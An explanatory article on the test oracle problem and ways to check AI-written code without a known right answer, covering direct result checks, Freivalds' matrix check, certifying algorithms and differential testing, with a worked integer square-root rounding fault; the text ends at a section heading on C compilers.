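# Checking AI-written code when the right output is unknown: the test oracle problem and differential, metamorphic and property-based testing

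## The oracle problem: judging output that nobody can look up

Testing software means running it on chosen inputs and deciding whether it behaves acceptably. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide a test into four parts: the input, the program, the output, and the test oracle, which is any procedure that decides whether the output is acceptable. For a function that recognises leap years, the input might be 1900 and the output "false". An oracle for this test needs the fact that 1900 was not a leap year, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Anyone can look up that rule. For much other software, nobody has the right answer, and working it out separately is about as hard as the job the program does. Testers call this the oracle problem.

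A specification is a statement, formal or in prose, of what the program should do. A fault is a mistake in the code, and a failure is a wrong output that the mistake causes on some input. A fault can stay in a program for years without causing a failure if nobody runs the program on an input that triggers it.

Cem Kaner, who taught software testing for many years, argues in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* that an oracle that always gives the right verdict is a myth. He illustrates two kinds of error with examples from Doug Hoffman, a writer on test automation. A missed fault occurs when a check accepts a program that did something wrong. For example, a program that needs ten hours to add 2 and 2 passes a test that only compares its answer with 4. A false alarm occurs when a check reports a failure where the code is right. A test that expects a printed page within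 a minute fails if another computer has just sent the printer a long document, even though the printer did what it should.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues of research from 1978 to 2012, expresses the two errors in logical form. Let G(a) mean that the behaviour a is correct, and D(a) that the oracle accepts it. An oracle is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that it accepts only correct behaviour and misses no faults. It is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts all correct behaviour and raises no false alarms. Oracles cannot in general be both. Many of the checks that testers can build in practice are unsound. They are partial oracles, which can reject some wrong outputs but cannot confirm that an output is right. Kaner observes that few people know offhand what 1.465732 × 2.74312 is, but anyone can reject 7,000,000. The same person would probably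 accept 4.12, although the product is about 4.02.

### Finding inputs and judging outputs

Testing therefore involves two jobs, choosing inputs and checking outputs, and researchers have made much more progress in automating the first. In their survey, Barr and colleagues count nearly four decades of work on generating test inputs. Search-based tools treat the choice of inputs as an optimisation problem. Dynamic symbolic execution collects the conditions that a program checks as it runs and solves them to find inputs that send the program down a different path. Barr and colleagues point out that none of this work provides a way to check the output.

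An input carries no information about its correct output. If a tool reaches every line of a program with a million inputs, someone still has to judge a million outputs. These are often harder to judge than the outputs of a hand-written test, because a person must first understand what situation an arbitrary input represents.

Fuzzing runs a program on a very large number of automatically generated inputs. It avoids the oracle problem by looking for a narrow class of failures, usually crashes and similar breakdowns, which are wrong on almost any input. This kind of fuzzing doesn't detect a wrong number printed by a program that finishes without crashing.

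### Programs for which no oracle is available

Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* gave the classic account of the problem. Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if one exists in principle but is impractical to use. Barr and colleagues quote her description of the clearest case, programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". An oracle can also exist but be impractical, for example in a payroll system with a hundred thousand employees. A clerk could recompute any one payslip by hand, but no employer will pay to have all of them recomputed every month.

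Weyuker thought such programs were common. According to Kaner, she held that testers can rarely attain an oracle and rely on partial ones instead, and practitioners took little notice until Hoffman made a similar argument at a conference in 1998. The word "non-testable" overstates the difficulty, since *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) draws on 137 papers about finding faults in these programs automatically. Patel and Hierons use the term interchangeably with "the oracle problem". They left out techniques that start from a specification or a model because, they reasoned, someone who faces the oracle problem has neither.

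Martin Davis and Weyuker had already proposed one remedy in 1981, the pseudo-oracle. This is a second, separately written program for the same task, and the tester compares its output with the first program's. A different team might write it, or the same team in a different programming language. If the task has only one right answer and the two outputs differ, the tester can tell that at least one program is wrong without knowing the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both programs may be wrong in the same way.

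### Where a verdict can come from

Barr and colleagues sort oracles into four groups, according to what the tester has to work from.

A specified oracle uses a formal statement of what the program should do. The survey's example is a rule for a stack, a store from which a program removes the newest item first. The rule says that adding an item and then removing one must give back the original stack, unless the stack was already full. A tool can run both sides of the rule and compare the results. If the results differ, either the code or the rule is wrong.

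Derived oracles are based on whatever else is available, such as the documentation, records of earlier runs, or another version of the program. A familiar example is regression testing, in which the tester assumes the previous release is correct and investigates any unintended change in behaviour. Pseudo-oracles are also derived oracles.

An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the particular program, because a crash or a memory leak is almost always an error, whatever the software is for. There are exceptions, such as a tool built to provoke crashes, which may crash when it is working correctly.

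When output can't be judged automatically, a person inspects it, and researchers try to make that inspection less work. In one experiment described in the survey, Sheeva Afshan and colleagues used a statistical model of language to make generated text inputs look more like real words. People then judged the test results faster and more accurately.

Research on test oracles does not closely match the needs of practice. Of the 694 publications the survey collected, 317 concern specified oracles and only 56 concern cases with no automated oracle. Yet according to the survey, for many systems and for most testing in industry, testers have neither formal specifications nor automated partial oracles and must check results by hand.

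There are several ways to do better than that without knowing the right answer:

- A direct result check compares an answer with the conditions that any right answer must meet.
- Differential testing compares the outputs of several implementations on the same input.
- Metamorphic testing compares the outputs of one program on related inputs.
- Property-based testing compares outputs with a rule that must hold for all valid inputs, while a tool searches random inputs for a counterexample.
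- Testers of numerical software compare the errors in a computed result with the errors that mathematical theory predicts.

A language model can write any of these checks, or it can judge the output itself. When it judges the output, its verdict may be based only on what it learned in training. Mughal and Bilal find no counterpart to this source of authority in the older classification.

### A one-line program with a rare failure

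A very small program is enough to show the problem. Suppose a developer asks an AI coding assistant for the integer square root of a whole number n, which is the largest whole number whose square does not exceed n. The assistant returns this Python function:

```python
import math

def integer_sqrt(n):
    return int(math.sqrt(n))
```

The code takes the ordinary square root and drops everything after the decimal point. This is mathematically correct, and on a computer it works for every small example a reviewer is likely to try and for many large ones.

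| n | Function returns | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 999999999999 | 999999 | 999999 |
| 4503599761588223 | 67108864 | 67108864 |
| 4503599761588224 | 67108865 | 67108864 |
| 9999999999999999 | 100000000 | 99999999 |

The function's answer in the last row is too large, because the square of 100000000 exceeds n by one. The square of 99999999 is 9999999800000001, which is below n.

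The cause is rounding. Python's `math.sqrt` uses double-precision floating point, which keeps 53 significant binary digits. This format can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, or 9007199254740992, but only the even ones between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴. The input 9999999999999999 lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers, 9999999999999998 and 10000000000000000, and the rule for ties rounds it up. The function then takes the square root of 10000000000000000, which is exactly 100000000, so `int` has no fractional part to remove.

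Converting the input more carefully would not have helped. The true square root of n is about 99999999.999999995. Just below 100000000, neighbouring floating-point numbers are about 0.000000015 apart, so the nearest one to the true root is 100000000.

This second kind of rounding also explains why small inputs are safe. The risky inputs are those one below a perfect square, n = k² − 1. Their square roots fall short of k by about 1/(2k). As long as k is no larger than 2²⁶, that shortfall is at least as wide as the spacing of floating-point numbers just below k, so the rounded root stays below k and `int` correctly cuts it down to k − 1. Above 2²⁶ the spacing doubles, and at k = 2²⁶ + 1 the shortfall is slightly less than half the new spacing, so the root rounds up to k. This gives the first failure, at n = 4503599761588224, just above 2⁵².

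The fault is present on every run but very rarely causes a failure. Between 2⁵² and 2⁵³, only one input fails for each perfect square, or about 28 million out of 4.5 quadrillion. A tester who drew numbers at random from that range would hit a failing input about once in 160 million draws. Even then, the program wouldn't crash, and the tester would see a round, plausible number.

### Why AI-written code makes this harder

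A human programmer could easily write the same line, but they could usually tell a reviewer which cases they had considered and why they chose this approach. A language model can also produce an explanation on request, but that explanation is more generated text and can fluently repeat the error in the code. For example, a model that writes `int(math.sqrt(n))` without accounting for rounding may well describe the function as exact.

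The person who submits the code may not know what the output should be, because people sometimes use AI for work they could not have done themselves. If the reviewer cannot solve the task either, nobody involved has an independent view of the right output.

Reviewers also have more code to judge. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer (a pull request is a bundle of proposed changes that colleagues can review before it joins the main code). By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5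 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

The company coped mainly by reviewing less by hand. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that a person reviewed with at least one written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. Changes labelled as AI-written after the mandate were also larger, with a median of 66 lines against 41 for the others.

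The study found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against the fear that unreviewed code would quickly break things. It is weaker evidence that the code was correct because, as He and colleagues acknowledge, such measures miss defects and maintenance problems. They register a fault only after somebody has recognised a failure, which the oracle problem makes difficult. For example, an integer square root function that is wrong once in 160 million large inputs would change neither figure.

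The figures also come from one company, which paid for AI tools without limits and encouraged their use. He and colleagues advise treating their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average, so reviewers elsewhere may be under less pressure. But they also cite a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which over 70% of developers reported using AI every day, so the difference may be small.

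## Checking an answer directly when that is cheaper than computing it

For some tasks, a reviewer can check a proposed answer without knowing how to compute it. The integer square root is one of them. A whole number r is the integer square root of n exactly when r² ≤ n < (r + 1)². The check takes two multiplications and needs no second program:

```python
def is_integer_sqrt(n, r):
    return r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
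```

The check rejects the faulty function's answer of 100000000 for n = 9999999999999999. Python's integers are exact at any size, so the check involves no rounding. The condition is the definition of the task written as code, and only one r meets it for each n, so the check accepts the correct output and rejects all others.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Matrix multiplication is a larger job whose result takes little computation to check. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To find the entry in row i and column j of the product AB, a program multiplies row i of A by column j of B, term by term, and adds up the results. Computing the whole product this way for two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, or 2 billion when n is 1000.

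Suppose a program returns a matrix C and its author claims that C = AB. Recomputing the product would cost as much as the original job. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a cheaper check in 1977, which Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, describe as follows:

1. Draw a random vector x of n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
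2. Compute Bx, and then multiply the result by A to get A(Bx).
3. Compute Cx and compare it with A(Bx). If any entry differs, reject C.

Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes about 2n² operations, and each round does this three times. With n = 1000, a round takes about 6 million operations and 20 rounds take about 120 million, roughly a seventeenth of the number needed to compute the product the ordinary way.

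If C is right, the two vectors always agree. If C is wrong, it passes a round with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let D = AB − C. Since C is wrong, D has at least one entry d_ij that is not zero. C passes only if every entry of Dx is zero, including entry i, which equals

d_ij·x_j + S,

where S is the sum of the other terms in row i. Fix all the entries of x except x_j, so that S is fixed too. Entry i is S if x_j = 0 and S + d_ij if x_j = 1. These two values differ, so at most one of them is zero. Since x_j takes each value with probability 1/2, C passes with probability at most 1/2. The rounds are independent, so a wrong C passes all 20 with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

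This probability comes from the coin flips, not from any assumption about the errors. It holds even if only one entry in a million is wrong, or if the program was written to deceive the checker, provided the program must output C before it has access to x.

Simpler checks lack this protection. One older method compares the row and column sums of C with the sums that A and B imply. Ji and colleagues give an example in which it fails:

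| | First row | Second row | Row sums | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right product | 5, 6 | 7, 6 | 11, 13 | 12, 12 |
| Columns swapped | 6, 5 | 6, 7 | 11, 13 | 12, 12 |

Swapping the columns leaves every sum unchanged. Freivalds' check detects the swap if x is (1, 0) or (0, 1) and misses it if x is (0, 0) or (1, 1). It misses the swap for exactly half of the possible vectors, so the bound of 1/2 cannot be improved in general.

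The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Floating-point rounding affects A(Bx) and Cx differently, so the two usually differ slightly even when C is as accurate as the machine allows. A check that requires the two to be equal then raises false alarms. *A note on "achieving security, robust cheating resistance, and high-efficiency"* (2016) points out this mistake in a published scheme for checking matrix products from an untrusted cloud service.

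The usual remedy is to accept differences up to some tolerance t, which weakens the guarantee. If t is at least as large as the rounding error in the check, C can pass only if the true value of every entry of Dx is between −2t and 2t. The two possible values of entry i still differ by d_ij, so they cannot both be in that range if |d_ij| > 4t. The bound of 1/2 therefore holds for errors larger than 4t, but smaller ones may pass every round. Ji and colleagues replace the zeros and ones with random numbers from a normal distribution. A wrong product then passes with probability zero in exact arithmetic, and with rounding it becomes less likely to pass as the error grows. For matrices of whole numbers, exact integer arithmetic avoids the problem.

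### Using a program to check itself

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a general theory of such checks. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, summarise what a program checker in this sense must do for a given input:

- If the program is right on all inputs, the checker accepts with high probability.
- If the program's output on the given input is wrong, the checker rejects with high probability.
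- If that output is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may do either.

The last rule is there because the checker may also run the program on other inputs. Blum and Kannan's checker for graph isomorphism does this. A graph is a set of points with links between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one gives the other. Suppose the program answers that G and H are not isomorphic. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels, and runs the program to test whether the shuffled graph is isomorphic to G. If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct program answers "yes" exactly when the checker picked G. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so the program's answer has only a one in two chance of matching the choice. Twenty repetitions again reduce the chance of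 missing the error to less than one in a million.

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed self-testing, which estimates how often a program is wrong, and self-correction, which gets right answers from a program that is occasionally wrong. Suppose a program P should multiply its input by a constant c and return the remainder after division by m. A self-tester draws random x and y and checks that P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y), with all arithmetic done modulo m. If P nearly always passes, it multiplies most inputs by some fixed constant. The tester then confirms that this constant is c by checking that P(r + 1) − P(r) = c for random r.

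To correct the answer for a particular x, the user draws a random r and computes P(x + r) − P(r). Each of x + r and r is equally likely to be any possible input, so if P is wrong on 1% of inputs, this calculation is wrong at most 2% of the time, even if P always fails on x. Taking the most common answer from several draws makes an error much less likely. The method only works for functions whose value at one point can be recovered from their values at random points, which excludes, for example, a tax rule with dozens of exceptions.

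### Programs that return evidence with the answer

A certifying algorithm makes its answer easy to verify by also returning a piece of evidence called a witness. For the greatest common divisor of a and b, the witness is a pair of whole numbers x and y. The checker confirms that the answer g divides both a and b, and that g = xa + yb. Any common divisor of a and b also divides xa + yb, so none can be larger than g. For example, a program that returns 21 for 1071 and 462 can add the witness x = −3, y = 7, since 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071 = 21. A program that wrongly returned 7 could not supply a witness, because 21 divides every number of the form 1071x + 462y but not 7.

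McConnell and colleagues trace their interest in these algorithms to a fault in LEDA, a library of algorithms that Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher developed. In 1991 LEDA gained a function that decides whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any links crossing. The developers had tested it on a few graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the function had classified as non-planar, together with a drawing in which no links crossed. They took some days to find the fault. The published algorithm was correct, but the programmer had implemented it incorrectly.

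The drawing showed whether the program's answer was right without anyone having to understand the code, and Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that programs should always justify their answers in this way. The revised function returns a planar layout if the answer is "yes". If the answer is "no", it returns a part of the graph that contains one of two small patterns that cannot be drawn without a crossing. A user needs to understand why these patterns rule out a planar drawing, but not why every non-planar graph contains one, or how the program found it. A reviewer can therefore check the answers of code written by a language model even if the code is far too complicated to follow, as long as the witness is simple.

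SAT solvers also produce such evidence. A SAT solver takes a formula made of true/false variables and looks for values that make it true. If it finds some, they serve as the witness, which the checker substitutes into the formula. If it reports that there are none, it can return a proof of unsatisfiability. This is a list of statements, each following from earlier ones by a simple rule, that ends in a contradiction. For example, the conditions "x or y", "x or not y" and "not x" cannot all be true, because the first two together imply x, which contradicts the third. A checker can verify each step without searching, although for hard formulas the proof may be far longer than the formula. Oertel's thesis on proof logging extends the approach to solvers that search for the best solution rather than any solution, and provides a formally verified checker for their proofs.

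### AlphaEvolve's multiplication scheme

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced an AI-produced result that others could check directly. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and a user-supplied evaluator scores each version. One of the programs it produced found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method needs 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, needs 49 when applied twice.

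The scheme consists of 48 steps. Step s forms a weighted sum L_s(A) of the entries of A and a weighted sum R_s(B) of the entries of B, multiplies the two sums, and adds the result to the entries of the answer with weights P_s. The claim is that for all 4 × 4 matrices A and B,

AB = L₁(A)R₁(B)P₁ + … + L₄₈(A)R₄₈(B)P₄₈.

A checker can verify this by comparing coefficients, without trying any matrices. Both sides are made up of products of one entry of A and one entry of B. A, B and the answer have 16 entries each, so there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4096 coefficients to compare. On the left, 64 of them are 1 and the rest are 0. Each coefficient on the right is a sum of 48 terms, and a computer can work them all out almost instantly. If all 4096 match, the scheme is right for every pair of matrices. This is much stronger than Freivalds' check, which covers one product at a time.

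The comparison must be exact, because weights that nearly fit would give a scheme that is only approximately correct. AlphaEvolve's search used floating-point numbers, so Novikov and colleagues rounded each weight to the nearest integer or half-integer before evaluating the scheme. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, which poses the unsolved problem of finding a scheme with 47 multiplications, also requires exact fractions, so a weight can be written as "1/2" but not as "0.5".

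The check showed that the formula is right and uses 48 multiplications. It didn't show that 48 is the minimum, or that the scheme is fast in practice, since additions also take time. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) later presented a version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations. The check also couldn't show that the result was new. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but those methods can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. An earlier DeepMind system had also found a scheme with 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2. A programmer who implements the scheme can still copy a weight incorrectly, so the code needs its own tests.

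### Limits of direct checks

Many tasks have no easy way to check an answer fully. A delivery company can easily confirm that a proposed route visits every customer and add up its length, but showing that no shorter route exists may be as hard as finding the best one. The easy checks are still useful as a partial oracle. The right amount on a payslip is whatever the pay rules produce, and there may be no simpler way to verify it than applying the rules.

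McConnell and colleagues report that producing a witness makes some programs, including planarity tests, two to ten times slower. They suggest that these slow programs can still generate test cases for a fast one that returns no witness.

The checker can also be wrong. McConnell and colleagues show how easily this happens with shortest paths. Suppose a program reports the distance of every town from a starting town. A checker confirms that the starting town has distance 0, that no road offers a shortcut, and that every other town's distance equals that of some neighbour plus the length of the road between them. This check is valid if all roads have positive length. But if town U is 1 km from the start and a road of length 0 connects U and V, a program that reports distance 0 for both towns passes, because each wrong distance equals the other plus 0. Checkers are usually short enough that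 formally proving them correct is practical, and Rizkallah verified one for shortest paths in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*.

A correct checker may also check less than its users assume. In November 2026 OpenAI published a manuscript, written by an internal model, that claims to settle how fast the number of operations needed for matrix multiplication must grow with the size of the matrices. Part of the argument has a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs. But according to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*, the Lean proof covers only methods that never divide, and the manuscript's claim is broader. Stating the right conditions can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints before they could steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

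Finally, a perfect check of some outputs proves nothing about the others. If a tester ran the faulty square root function on a million random inputs between 2⁵² and 2⁵³ and checked each result with `is_integer_sqrt`, the chance of finding the fault would be only about 0.6%. A developer can instead build the check into the program, so that it runs on every output before anyone uses it. The function would still fail on the same inputs, but it would report an error rather than return a wrong number.

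## Comparing the code with another implementation

When an answer has no cheap direct check, a tester can still compare it with the output of a second program. Differential testing does this on a very large number of inputs. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, describes how engineers at the computer maker Digital applied it to compilers for the programming language C. The procedure suits almost any software:

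1. Choose a reference implementation, the program whose output counts as right until someone shows otherwise.
2. Generate many valid inputs.
3. Run both programs on each input, with a time limit, because an endless loop is also a failure.
4. Bring the outputs to a common form, so that irrelevant differences disappear.
5. Investigate every remaining disagreement.
6. Reduce the input to a smaller one on which the programs still disagree.
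7. Decide which program is wrong, or whether the specification allows both outputs.

Generating valid inputs can take a lot of work. Digital's engineers built test programs at seven levels of quality, starting with random characters, which rarely got past the first stage of a compiler. The engineers could not compare results until the fourth level, where every name was declared, the types were consistent, and some programs compiled and ran. Compiler settings are also inputs, and the first time the engineers generated them at random, they found a compiler that could not compile its own header files.

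### Choosing the reference

When the hard part of a task is speed, a tester can compare the code with a slow brute-force version. For a route planner, this can be a few lines that try every order of visits and keep the shortest route. Such a program is easy to review, but it only works on small inputs. Eight customers can be visited in 40,320 different orders and fifteen in more than a trillion, so the comparison can't reveal faults that appear only on routes with many stops.

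The previous release of the software can serve as the second implementation, so nobody has to write one. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes this practice at Google, where engineers run two versions of the software on the same input. The comparison misses any fault that both releases share, and it flags every deliberate correction as a disagreement.

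A rival product is written by other people, often from the same published standard, but it may be no more reliable than the code under test. At Digital, most of the bugs that the engineers found were in the comparison compilers, although they also found and corrected a significant number in their own.

An executable formal model is a specification written as a program, simple enough for people to read and prove theorems about. Writing one requires specialists, so it makes most sense where a wrong output would do serious harm.

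A language model can write a second version in minutes. The reviewer can ask for the simplest possible algorithm and supply only the task description, so the model cannot copy mistakes from the first program. Both versions may still contain the same misreading of an ambiguous requirement, but a disagreement between them is as useful as a disagreement with any other reference implementation.

### Amazon's Cedar

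Cedar is a language for access rules, such as "interns may not create task lists". Cedar checks each request against the rules and returns "allow" or "deny". A wrong "allow" could expose private data. According to *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024), the developers wrote the production code in the language Rust and a separate model in Lean. The model leaves out optimisations, detailed error messages and the parser (the part that reads the text of a rule). It has 1,673 lines, compared with 15,693 in the production code.

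The developers proved in Lean that the model has certain properties, for example that a matching "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. Those proofs apply only to the model, so to gain confidence that the Rust code behaves the same way, the developers run both on millions of random inputs, for six hours a day on each group of tests. The model is fast enough for this, taking a median of 6 microseconds per authorisation, compared with 10 for the Rust code.

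| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Proving properties of the model | 4 |
| Comparing the Rust code with the model | 10 |
| Testing properties of the Rust code alone | 11 |

When the two programs disagreed, it was not always clear which one was wrong. Of the ten bugs from the comparison, Disselkoen and colleagues describe two as errors in the Rust code and one as an error in the model, which rejected the valid network address "::". They describe the other seven only as differences. In one of these, the two programs measured the length of a text differently, because "length" can mean bytes, character codes or visible characters. The developers eventually removed the feature because it confused users more than it helped them.

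The paper also lists nine bugs that the tests missed. In each case, the tests either did not cover the relevant function or did not generate an input that triggered the bug. For example, the generator built only well-formed rules, so the tests could not find a parser crash caused by malformed ones.

Good inputs took a lot of work to generate. If the generator had produced rules and requests separately, most rules would have referred to users or attributes that didn't exist, so it first creates a schema, which defines what can exist, and then produces data, rules and requests that fit it. Even then, 35.5% of the conditions in the rules were just "true" or "false", so the developers added a second generator that cut this to 9.7%. Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* that the first working generator took about six months and 5,400 lines, over three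 times the length of the model. The developers then had to revise it in 39 of the next 41 months to keep up with changes to Cedar.

### False alarms and lenient comparisons

Two correct programs can produce different outputs. The tester needs to filter out these differences, but every filter can also hide a real failure.

| Source of the difference | Example | Usual remedy | What the remedy can hide |
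|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined behaviour | A C program reads a variable that it never set | Discard the input | A compiler that crashes on this input |
| Unspecified order | A database may return rows in any order | Sort both outputs | Rows in the wrong order when the user asked for a particular one |
| Rounding | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which addition comes first | Accept small differences | A small but real error |
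| Nondeterminism | The output includes the current time | Fix the clock or delete the field | A wrong date |
| Permitted differences | Two compilers word an error message differently | Compare only whether an error occurred | A rejection for the wrong reason |

Undefined behaviour is a particular problem in C, because the language standard places no requirements on what happens after certain mistakes. When Digital's engineers found a disagreement, they regenerated the test program with a check around each arithmetic operation, and discarded the test if a check detected a violation. Running one program twice on the same input shows which parts of its output vary because of nondeterminism.

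A comparison that checks only whether an error occurred can be nearly worthless, because two programs that reject every input agree perfectly. A tester should therefore also count how many inputs produced a real result. It is safer to start with an exact comparison and relax it only for differences that someone has explained. The tester can then plant a few faults to check whether the relaxed comparison still detects them. *CompCert4Lean* (2026), which describes a C compiler that AI coding agents ported to Lean, reports planting faults to check a comparison that covered 22,062 test records.

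### The square root function against an exact version

The faulty `integer_sqrt` function makes a good test of the method. A binary search that uses only whole numbers can serve as its reference:

```python
def integer_sqrt_exact(n):
    low, high = 0, n + 1
    while high - low > 1:
        mid = (low + high) // 2
        if mid * mid <= n:
            low = mid
        else:
            high = mid
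    return low
```

At every stage the square of `low` is at most n and the square of `high` is greater than n. When `high` is `low` + 1, `low` is the answer. For any n below 2⁶³ this takes at most 63 steps.

Suppose a tester draws n uniformly at random below 2⁶³. If n is at least 2⁶², its square root is at least 2³¹, where neighbouring floating-point numbers are 2⁻²¹ apart. The function fails when the true root is less than about half that distance, or 2⁻²², below a whole number. Since the roots of successive n are spread almost evenly between one whole number and the next, about one input in 2²² fails. (The rounding of n itself moves the boundary for individual squares but almost cancels out on average.)

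The spacing halves each time the root drops below a power of two. The failing share is therefore 2⁻²³ for n between 2⁶⁰ and 2⁶², 2⁻²⁴ between 2⁵⁸ and 2⁶⁰, and so on. These ranges contain 1/2, 3/8 and 3/32 of all the numbers below 2⁶³, so the overall chance of a failure is

(1/2)·2⁻²² + (3/8)·2⁻²³ + (3/32)·2⁻²⁴ + … = (5/7)·2⁻²² ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁷.

On average, one random input in 5.9 million exposes the fault, so a million random inputs have only a 16% chance of exposing it.

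Suppose the tester instead draws a random whole number k and tests n = k² − 1. Even a tester who knows nothing about floating-point rounding has a good reason to do this, because the right answer changes at each perfect square and programs often fail at such boundaries. The largest k whose square is below 2⁶³ is 3,037,000,499. The function fails for every k above 2²⁶ (67,108,864), so a random k exposes the fault 97.8% of the time.

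In 2017 this comparison settled an argument on a Python mailing list. Steve D'Aprano had claimed that the floating-point version was exact for all n up to 2⁵³, and said he had "only proved this is correct, not tested it". Angelico (2017), in *Challenge*, replied with n = 4503599761588224, the smallest input on which that version fails. He had found it almost immediately by testing perfect squares and their neighbours.

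Whole numbers need an exact comparison, because a lenient one would have hidden most of these failures. By default, Python's `math.isclose` accepts a difference of up to one part in a billion. When n is above about 10¹⁸, the wrong root is too large by less than that, so `math.isclose` accepts it. About 97% of the failing inputs below 2⁶³ are in this range.

A built-in function is not automatically a safe reference either. A Ruby user suspected that `Integer.sqrt` gave wrong results on inputs up to 10¹⁸, because a program that used it failed on a code-grading website while one that used binary search passed. The user could not reproduce the failure locally.

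### Reducing a failing input

A randomly generated input that exposes a failure may be hundreds of lines long, with only a few that matter. John Regehr, who reported about 500 compiler bugs, recalls in *Design and Evolution of C-Reduce (Part 1)* that reducing the test programs by hand became the bottleneck.

Delta debugging automates this. The tool removes a chunk of the input and runs the test again. If the failure still occurs, it keeps the shorter input, and otherwise it restores the chunk. When it can't remove any chunk of the current size, it tries smaller ones, and it stops when it can't remove even a single line or character. Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, used it to reduce the 95 user actions preceding a crash of the Mozilla web browser to three, and an 896-line web page to the one line that caused the failure.

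Deleting chunks does not work as well on programs, because their parts depend on one another. Removing a parameter from a function, for example, breaks every call that still supplies it. *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (Regehr, Chen and colleagues, 2012) introduces C-Reduce, a tool that can remove the parameter and the matching arguments together. It cycles through more than 50 kinds of change, such as replacing `a+b` with `a` or substituting a function's body for a call to it, until none makes the program smaller. On 98 programs of 37 to 297 KB that made compilers fail, its results were on average over 25 times smaller than those of a widely used tool that deletes lines.

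Reduction can also turn a useful test into a false alarm. Regehr and colleagues describe a program that sets x to 2 and returns x + 1. One compiler correctly produces 3 and a faulty one does not. If the reducer deletes the line that sets x, the compilers may still disagree, but only because x no longer has a defined value. The reducer would keep this shorter program and lose the real fault. To prevent this, C-Reduce runs external tools that detect undefined behaviour and rejects any invalid version. A reducer for payroll records needs a similar safeguard, or it may delete an employee's start date and preserve only a disagreement about missing dates.

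### Deciding which program is wrong

When two square root implementations disagree, `is_integer_sqrt` can check each output. Where there is no direct check, somebody has to work out the correct output by hand from the reduced input and the specification. Just changing the code to match the reference is risky, because the reference may be wrong.

With three or more implementations, a tester can suspect whichever one disagrees with the rest. McKeeman suggests measuring the quality of competing compilers this way, by running a million tests and counting how often each departs from the majority. When a compiler disagrees with the majority, its developers can either fix it or prove the majority wrong.

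Votes are harder to count when the comparison allows for rounding. If it accepts differences of up to 0.01, then 1.000 matches 1.008 and 1.008 matches 1.016, but 1.000 doesn't match 1.016. The tester has to decide beforehand whether results like these form a majority.

Voting can also choose among several AI-written versions of the same program. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, present DiffCodeGen, which asks a language model for many versions, in some cases by rewording the request. It runs a fuzzer on one version to collect inputs, runs every version on those inputs, and sorts the versions into two groups by behaviour. It then returns the most typical member of the larger group. This improved results with all four language models tested, and choosing a version took no further model calls. However, the fuzzer chooses inputs by which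 parts of one version's code they reach, so it may miss a special case that only another version handles.

The majority can also be wrong. If three of five versions of the square root function use `int(math.sqrt(n))`, those three give the same wrong answer for n = 4503599761588224, and the vote rejects the two correct versions.

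## What comparison has found in compilers, SMT solvers and certificate validation

Differential testing has found hundreds of faults in software that experts had already tested for years. The best-documented results come from C compilers, SMT solvers (programs that decide whether any values make a logical formula true) and the libraries browsers use to verify a website's identity.

### Csmith and C compilers

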